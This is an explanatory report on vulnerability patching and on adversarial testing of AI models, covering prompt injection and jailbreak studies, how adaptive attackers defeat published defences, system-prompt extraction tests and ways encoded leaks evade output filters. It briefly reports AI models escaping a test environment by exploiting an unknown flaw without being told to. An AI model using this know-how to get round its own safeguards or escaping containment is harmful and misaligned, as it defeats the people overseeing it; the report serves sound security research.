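A known flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to study whether public disclosure makes vendors act sooner. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly when CERT/CC was not involved.

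The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' data went without a patch and questioned whether publicity speeds up repair at all. But the plot does not adjust for differences between the flaws disclosed publicly and those reported privately. If finders take the most dangerous flaws to the vendor privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws faster, private reports will appear to work better even if publicity helps. The same problem affects Arora and colleagues' estimate to some degree, because flaws were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure.

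Faster patches from vendors protect only the customers who install them. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed installation with *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive. It created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used, and required federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. Most deadlines were between one and three weeks, though agencies had six months to fix some older flaws.

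*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws listed in the catalogue. It used internet scans for vulnerable machines by Bitsight, Edwards's employer, which covered more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. Organisations had fixed half of the listed flaws within 174 days of detection, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Severity explains part of this difference, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, against 30% of the others. Among critical flaws alone, organisations still fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast. Among medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference.

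Most organisations in the data had no legal duty to meet the deadlines, and overall only 40% of listed flaws were gone in time. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

Some of that advantage may be due to the directive. State and local governments, which it did not bind, seem to have been slow, so being a public body does not explain the agencies' better record. But federal agencies may have had more security staff or better inventories of their machines, and Edwards gives no comparison from before 2021. If the directive helped, it did so without penalising agencies that missed a deadline, though they had to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal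 Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### The new American deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026). Under it, agencies sort vulnerabilities by four questions: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. One of CISA's reasons for the change was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

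The deadlines now range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check the machine for signs that an attacker has already got in. For the least urgent, they can wait until the next major upgrade or rebuild. A flaw's category can change, so an agency may get more time if it disconnects the machine from the internet, or less if the flaw is added to the catalogue.

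Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. From the same date, FedRAMP will require the services it certifies to follow matching rules. A provider that does not follow them can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, and then loses it. This sanction is heavier than any in the old directive, and it applies to private companies, including any that host AI products for the government under a FedRAMP certificate.

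The new time limit for patching can start before an attacker has used a flaw. It starts when CISA lists the flaw or when an agency records it on a machine, whichever comes first, according to *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), an independent researcher's essay on the economics of patching. This could tempt agencies to look for flaws less. Sistany thinks CISA avoids this problem because agencies already send their scan results to a federal dashboard automatically, so CISA would notice if one stopped looking.

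### How to separate the rule from the firm

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a study of why organisations patch or delay, assumes that CISA's directives and similar pressure from the Federal Trade Commission have changed behaviour, but notes that little data existed to test this. Even with plentiful data, comparing organisations that comply with security rules to those that do not can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways.

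If shops that follow the payment-card industry's security rules suffered half as many breaches as other shops, the rules may have made the difference, or the compliant shops may have had bigger security teams that would have protected them anyway. Comparisons between hospitals, or between makers of connected devices, can have the same problem. Size alone could create such a gap, since Edwards found that larger organisations repaired listed flaws faster.

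Random assignment would solve the problem. A government can rarely apply a law to randomly chosen firms, but it could randomly choose which firms to inspect or warn first, then compare their repair times with those of firms not yet inspected or warned.

A more practical design is to compare a group covered by a rule with one that isn't, before and after the rule takes effect. If federal agencies had fixed 30% of dangerous flaws on time before a directive and 45% afterwards, while comparable companies went from 30% to 35%, researchers would credit the directive with 10 percentage points, the difference between the two improvements. This works only if the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the directive. Researchers can also compare firms just above and just below a legal size limit, since these should be alike in most other ways.

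Edwards compared agencies with everyone else at a single point in time, so the comparison cannot separate the directive's effect from older differences. A study could follow the same flaw in the same organisations before and after CISA listed it. That would remove differences between organisations, but not the effect of the attacks that led CISA to list the flaw, which might have prompted repairs without any directive. Comparing agencies with organisations the directive doesn't bind, at the same moment, would help separate the effect of the attacks from that of the directive. Researchers could also study FedRAMP's rules by comparing certified cloud services with similar uncertified ones before and after December 2026.

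Researchers can measure repair times more reliably than breaches, although the purpose of the rules is to prevent breaches. Scanners can record when flaws are fixed, but victims may hide breaches or never notice them. A law that makes firms report breaches will also raise the number of known breaches, even if fewer occur.

### Attacks before the patch, and patches that fail

Customers can install a patch only once the vendor has written it. *Talos* (2017), a paper proposing temporary workarounds for flaws that have no patch yet, found that vendors patched 43.4% of the flaws in its sample within a week of disclosure, but took more than 30 days to patch a significant number of others. The researchers traced the bug reports for 21 of the flaws and found that writing the patch took considerable time and effort.

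A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor repaired, then attack customers who have not updated. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours of this practice in his 2004 paper. He thought wider use of automatic patching would reduce the damage, although a fast worm released soon after disclosure could still do a lot of harm. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on research that compared attackers and defenders over 15 months. In about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them. Which rate was higher depended partly on when somebody published working attack code.

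Some machines remain vulnerable for years. In 2023, some organisations' machines still had Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. Those organisations met CISA's deadline for fixing it only 0.44% of the time. Edwards also found a flaw from 2012 unusually often in schools and universities, and he thinks neglected equipment may be the reason. A duty on vendors to publish patches does little to protect such machines, because the patches have existed for a decade.

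Some patches also fail. *Talos* found that nine of the flaws each took developers two to six attempts to repair correctly. Until the last attempt, a customer who had installed every update promptly would still have been vulnerable. Other patches fix the flaw but break something else, which gives cautious administrators a reason to wait and test. *To Patch or Not to Patch* points out that such bad experiences affect how organisations treat later updates. A short deadline limits testing, so the deadline's benefit depends on the quality of vendors' patches.

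### AI-found flaws and the patching load of 2026

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when directed to do so, according to Sistany. Anthropic judged a broad release unwise and gave access to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute also saw the model discover flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks on its own, though against poorly defended networks. In July, as described earlier, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

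Rescorla thought rediscovery unlikely because researchers look in different places and most flaws stay hidden. If defenders and criminals can both cheaply run capable AI models over the same code, criminals are more likely to find any given flaw, which strengthens the case for fixing it. But the models may also reveal far more flaws than anyone had counted, in which case fixing a few hundred would remove only a small share of them. Nobody has yet repeated the OpenBSD study with flaws found by AI.

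Defenders were already struggling before Mythos Preview appeared. Sistany cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which drew on more than a billion detection records:

| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to full resolution | 32 days | 43 days |

The security firm Qualys, which contributed data, found that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days for the flaws that organisations closed, while detected instances of catalogued flaws rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If Verizon and Qualys counted in the same way, organisations fixed about a fifth more instances than in the year before and still fell behind. The figures end before Project Glasswing began, so they cannot show its effect, but they show that organisations had little spare capacity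 when models started to find flaws at scale.

AI can also write patches. Recent research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some collections of test cases, where "plausible" means that the original attack fails and the existing tests still pass. Sistany doubts that this will clear the backlog, because somebody has already located and described the flaws in these collections, and much of the work of a repair comes after the patch is written. Developers have to check what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions that customers still use, and schedule a release. He says he knows of no published breakdown of this work, and his claim would fail if writing the patch turned out to take most of the effort.

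He also expects the leftover flaws to be worse than average. Teams tend to do easy repairs first, such as replacing an outdated library. A mistake in how two services trust each other is hard to correct because so much depends on it, and useful to an attacker for the same reason. Some easily fixed flaws can also be very dangerous, such as those in code that reads files from untrusted sources. Still, a company that has fixed 60% of its known flaws has probably removed less than 60% of the danger.

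CISA responded to the growing load of repairs by letting agencies postpone the least urgent ones. Sistany agrees with this decision, arguing that agencies would ignore an order to patch everything at once. But he points out that three of CISA's four questions concern how likely an outsider is to find or use a flaw, and that these estimates become less reliable as flaws get easier to find. Under the criteria, which attackers can also read, a deep flaw in an isolated system goes to the bottom of the list.

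### What carries over to AI products

The code around an AI model has the same kinds of flaw as other software, so most of this evidence applies to it directly. If the recruitment tool described earlier has a faulty PDF library, employers who run it on their own machines will probably install the patch as unevenly as the organisations in Edwards's data. A provider that hosts its product can fix it without waiting for customers to install a patch, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but still has to patch its own servers and libraries. The patching provisions of the Cyber Resilience Act mainly require vendors to supply updates, but much of the delay comes after an update is released.

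The OpenBSD result may apply less well to AI products, even for ordinary code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in seven and a half years. A company that rewrites its AI product every few months gives researchers little time to find the flaws in any version, and each rewrite may add new ones.

The depletion studies have no clear counterpart for the model itself. They count separate flaws that someone introduced and someone else can remove, but a jailbreak can be reworded in countless ways, with no agreement on whether the versions count as one weakness or many. Retraining against one wording may make others less effective or leave them untouched, which affects how long the repair lasts.

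CISA's deadlines depend even more clearly on whether a fix exists. A flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, CISA has evidence that attackers are trying to use it, and a remedy is available. EchoLeak could have qualified if attackers had used it, because Microsoft closed the reported route. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads could not qualify, however often attackers exploited it, because there is no remedy for agencies to install by a deadline.

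Sistany's preferred measure has the same problem. He wants vendors to report, for each release, the share of known flaws they have fixed, and he does not count a mitigation as a fix because the flaw is still in the product. By that standard, an AI developer with excellent filters and refusal training would report almost no progress on jailbreaks. But a developer that counted each blocked wording as a fix could report nearly 100%, even if attackers could find another in a few minutes.

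## What can an adversarial test show, and what can it not show?

An adversarial test can prove that an AI system has a weakness, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it has none. The result depends heavily on who attacks and how long they keep trying. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many defences that had stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed set failed against attackers who learned from each attempt.

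### The steps of a test

Suppose the online shop described earlier wants to know whether a stranger's email can make its assistant reveal another customer's address. The testers start with a threat model in which the attacker can send emails and read the replies, but cannot see the system prompt or the model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: to the model's weights and internal calculations, to its outputs and the probabilities behind them, or to its outputs alone. A good result holds only for the access the testers assumed.

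The testers then define the harmful outcome so that they can count it, for example "the reply contains the postal address of anyone except the sender". In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) chose outcomes that do no direct harm. In one scenario, a user books a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to log blood pressure readings. A model may reject a stranger's order to empty a bank account because its training covered theft, yet still follow a stranger's harmless orders. The researchers wanted to measure the tendency to follow harmless orders separately.

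Testers can replay a static list of attacks, run a program that writes new ones (usually another language model), or recruit people to attack the system. They also set a limit on attempts, such as 100 per scenario. A success rate means little without that limit, since an attack that fails ten times may work on the thousandth attempt.

A person or a program must then decide whether each attempt succeeded. Ordinary code can check whether an address was sent outside the shop. For a vaguer outcome, such as useful advice on making a weapon, testers often use another AI model as a judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are unreliable because crafted text can fool them too. The researchers checked their own successful attacks by hand.

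The attack success rate is usually the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, though some researchers instead use the share of scenarios with at least one success. If testers make 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and succeed ten times, all in two scenarios, the rate is 0.5% of attempts but 10% of scenarios. The 10% matters more to the shop, because an attacker needs only one success.

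Finally, the testers measure how much a defence interferes with legitimate use, because an assistant that ignored every email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often an agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

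### How much a clean run proves

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no success can ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible. Statisticians usually set that limit at a chance of 5%, so the testers solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 attempts without a success and about 0.3% after 1,000. Testers would need about 300,000 such attempts to bring it down to 0.001%.

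A bound of 0.3% may sound reassuring, but attackers can keep trying. If the true rate is 0.1%, which 1,000 clean attempts cannot rule out, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^10,000

This is above 99.99%, and the attacker can expect about ten successes.

The same arithmetic applies to published scores. Gray Swan, a company that also tests models for large AI developers, records safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 1.4% for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

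Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. Suppose the shop's testers make 1,000 attempts by sending each of ten emails 100 times. If the wording almost entirely determines the outcome, they have in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 0.3%. Repetition can also inflate the count of successes. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated.

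### Why the bound fails against an adaptive attacker

The bound applies to the average success rate of the kind of attack the testers used. Real attackers look for one input that works, and they use each failure to decide what to try next. If one email in a billion would fool the shop's assistant, testers who picked emails at random would almost certainly never find it, but someone who could see which attempts came close might find it within a few hundred tries.

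Kurakin and colleagues' results show that the bound can be far too low when the attackers are weak. They tested Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, in 100 scenarios. Attackers built on three weaker Gemini models made up to 150 attempts in each scenario and never succeeded. By the usual formula, 100 scenarios without a successful attack put the upper bound at about 3%. When the researchers used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

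Attackers also apply what they learn from one target to the next. In another experiment, the researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against the strongest attacker, which started with no record of earlier successes. The model resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker kept no record, but in only 5% when the attacker added each new success to a shared list. The attempts were therefore far from independent, and the order of the scenarios could affect the result.

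An attacker who has found a working input can use it again, so a low success rate across all attempts understates the risk from that attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When the organisers repeated a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

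### Defences that passed static tests

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. For each defence, the team chose the adaptive method it thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

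The defences that failed had very different designs. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, some retrain the model on examples of attacks, some are separate filters, and some run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly knows nothing about. One of these hidden checks, MELON, failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who did not know about it and in 95% against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

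The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for the automated search. The 100% means that at least one participant broke each case, so it does not show that a typical person would beat the program.

The researchers in this study tested whether each defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much effort it took. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. Two studies from June 2026 used attackers with tighter limits.

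*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. The attacker could see only how often an injection succeeded, did not know which defence was in place, and had six rounds to improve each injection. Anyone who can post text that an agent will read and pay for access to a good language model could mount the same attack. Even this limited attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini.

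He and colleagues compared seven existing defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office messaging. For each defence, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack, then averaged the success rates across defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones.

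| Defence | How it works | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrained model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter on incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini |
| DataFilter | Filter on incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini |
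| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini |
| Average across defences | Various | 21.7% | 41.8% | He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |

The doubling in the last row is the least reliable comparison in the table. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from using easier cases. With only 40 cases, the margin of error is also large, about 15 percentage points either way for a single defence with a 50% success rate. The other two studies also found an increase, but the size of this one is uncertain.

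PIGuard shows how much a score depends on the attacker. Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the best earlier adaptive method on the same budget. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% in a different test, with far more computing power and access to the filter's confidence scores. A developer could describe the same product as stopping every attack or fewer than a third of them, depending on the test.

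A low attack success rate does not always mean that the defence worked. The static attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence added to that model would have seemed excellent. To notice this, testers need to run the same attack on the model without the defence.

Test results also depend on the tasks chosen. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left open. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, static attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when users let outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For the two more specific types of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. A company that tests its agent only with precise requests will therefore underestimate the danger to customers who delegate more.

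Some defences held up much better. Two of those that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it, so rewording an injection does not help the attacker if their rules are right. (Some of the same researchers designed ROPE.) CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. DRIFT, which also restricts the agent, cut the share of tasks completed on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model and still let adaptive attacks through.

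He and colleagues also designed a defence that trains the model to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a static test would give, but the designers ran the test themselves, and most of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also done well until outsiders attacked them.

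### The filter that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defences last. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a model's system prompt. An automated attacker then made ten attempts per round to extract them, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers tested nine configurations: an undefended baseline, six single defences and two combinations. They scored each leak from 0 to 1 and treated 0.9 or more as critical.

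| Configuration | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Filter on the model's output | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |

In a preliminary test of 25 rounds, none of the defences in this table had a critical leak. Longer runs were mostly uneventful until a sudden breakthrough, so small early leaks were a poor guide to how soon a defence would fail. The researchers conclude that tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defence look stronger than it is. Even 100 rounds may be too few, since two defences in their data survived more than 240.

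The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that used it, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000. A more serious problem is that the scoring program also looked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked almost exactly the responses that the program could count as leaks. A response that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter without being counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring could miss encoded or reworded leaks. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and that the paper recommends.

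The result does support the limited claim that code outside the model can stop an application from printing certain known strings, however well an attacker manipulates the model. But this works only for secrets that someone can list in advance. Instructions for making a weapon have no fixed wording, so an exact-match filter cannot stop a model from giving them. The failure of the input filter after 39 rounds also shows that placing a check outside the model is not enough. That filter had to catch requests that attackers can phrase in endless ways, whereas the output filter had to recognise only a short list of strings.

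Another configuration combined all the defences except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but only fragments, with a worst score of 0.1. Several imperfect defences together did much better than any of them alone. The researchers' main conclusion, that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, somewhat obscures this result.

### Public competitions

Competitions let many people with different ideas attack the same models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public competition up to that time. Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every type of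 task.

Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The organisers preferred to divide successes by user sessions, which gave an average of 12.7%. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the best attacks. Against most models, a single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and 10 to 100 attempts were enough in nearly all of them.

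More capable models showed some tendency to be more robust, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed considerably in robustness despite being similarly capable.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition limited to indirect prompt injection. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A successful attack had to trigger a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Although these rates are lower than those from the spring of 2025, comparing the two competitions cannot show how much models had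 improved, because the tasks were different and attackers also had to hide what they had done.

The correlation between capability and attack success was again weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation weaker than about −0.55 would not reach significance, so the competition could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Kurakin and colleagues' tests fit that view, because the capable open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each resisted in only 1 of 100 scenarios at the full budget.

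Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages most real attackers would lack, but they had only one turn in which to mislead the agent. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept near copies, and one family of 63 almost identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

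The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, reports that Gray Swan has repeated the prompt injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026. By autumn, recent Gemini models and some Claude models were failing on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that its latest models had become too good for commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI trained an automated attacker.

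Low attack success rates can also mean that fewer people are able to mount good attacks. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have become substantially more robust, but that fewer people are now able and willing to test them because attacks on agents take more technical skill. In October the company opened its largest contest so far, on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes. A broader competition followed from 16 to 27 November, and its success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

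### The claims a test can support

One reproducible success proves a weakness, however many other attempts failed. It can also suggest weaknesses in other products. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

A test can also compare two versions of a system if the attacker and the budget are the same. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 31 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 and Gemini 4 Argon in 87, with 150 attempts each. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, and two of the weaker attackers did slightly better against the newer one. Gemini 4 Argon's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

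To compare versions of a model fairly, the same attacker has to start again on each one with the same tools and number of attempts. Replaying old attacks is not enough, because competition organisers share successful attacks with the developers of the models concerned, who may train on them. A new version can then resist the old attacks without being much harder to fool in new ways. Old competition attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon less than 1% of the time, but an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in a third of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections outside the model, so a finished product might have done better.

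A well-designed test can also estimate how much effort an attack takes, in attempts, hours or money. Reporting that a defence lasted about 2,500 attempts against a particular attacker is more useful than calling it secure, because a company can compare that effort with what an attacker would gain. The estimate requires testers to keep the attacker the same. Deep and colleagues found that undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked itself, so Claude may have been more resistant to attack, a weaker attacker, or both.

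Such estimates also go out of date, even if nobody changes the product. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the most successful attacker was the newest and most capable Gemini model. A company that measured its assistant's resistance with last year's attacker would need to repeat the test with a newer one.

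## Do fixes to AI models last?

A fix to a trained model usually makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but attackers can look for ways around it. Experts now need many hours, rather than minutes, to jailbreak some of the best-defended models, mostly because of better filters, but this improvement covers only a few kinds of dangerous request. Prompt injection has been harder to fix, so some engineers concentrate on limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. Developers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

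### Retraining on known attacks

Developers who retrain a model on successful attacks hope it will also resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences based on this idea: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injection. Their designers had trained them on a wide mixture of generated attacks, but each defence failed against attacks that the team adapted to it.

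With another defence, RPO, the developer adds text to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program finds this text by searching for wording that blocks a collection of known jailbreaks. Two automated attacks beat RPO in 96% and 98% of cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks without protecting against others. They also saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without such prompts.

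Their attackers had far more computing power than most criminals would use on one target, so retraining may still stop ordinary attackers. The defence that He and colleagues trained, described in the previous section, kept the success rates of six adaptive attacks at or below 10%. But even a good result against adaptive attacks can be temporary. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen image-recognition defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

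Retraining is also expensive and, as noted earlier, can make the model worse at harmless tasks.

### Learning from a single example

Filters are quicker to change. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer could block a whole family of new jailbreaks after seeing one example. In their approach, the developer watches for new attacks, has a language model write many variations of each one, and trains a filter on the variations.

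The researchers compared five ways of using the variations. The best was to retrain a filter that screens the user's input. After the filter had been trained on one example of each type of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same types and more than 15 for attacks of different types. If a jailbreak had worked 60% of the time, these factors would bring its success rate down to 0.25% if it was of the same type as an example and 4% if it was not.

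The gap between the two factors shows how much protection depends on a new attack resembling ones the developer has already seen. The experiment also used a fixed set of attacks, so it did not test how attackers would respond to the updated filter. Whoever finds a new jailbreak can also use it freely until somebody notices a first example.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to build a filter that also stops attacks nobody has seen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, including translations, rewordings and known styles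 of jailbreak, and the developers train two filters on them. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it before it is finished. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the constitution and generate new training data.

The filters aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

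Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the attempt (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

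One reported attack at first seemed to succeed because an ordinary programming mistake let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. A programmer could fix that mistake completely, unlike a gap in what the filter recognises.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a more practical version. A model with this filter refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The filter raised the share of real users' requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

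Further testing revealed two classes of attack that could get past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the fix, a new filter called the exchange classifier that judges each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it, instead of the answer alone. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the older system. The team then cut the cost by checking every exchange with a cheap filter and sending only suspicious ones to an expensive filter.

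In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. It multiplies numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer by a set of learned weights, and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate filter also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

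final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Combining the probe with the separate filter helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

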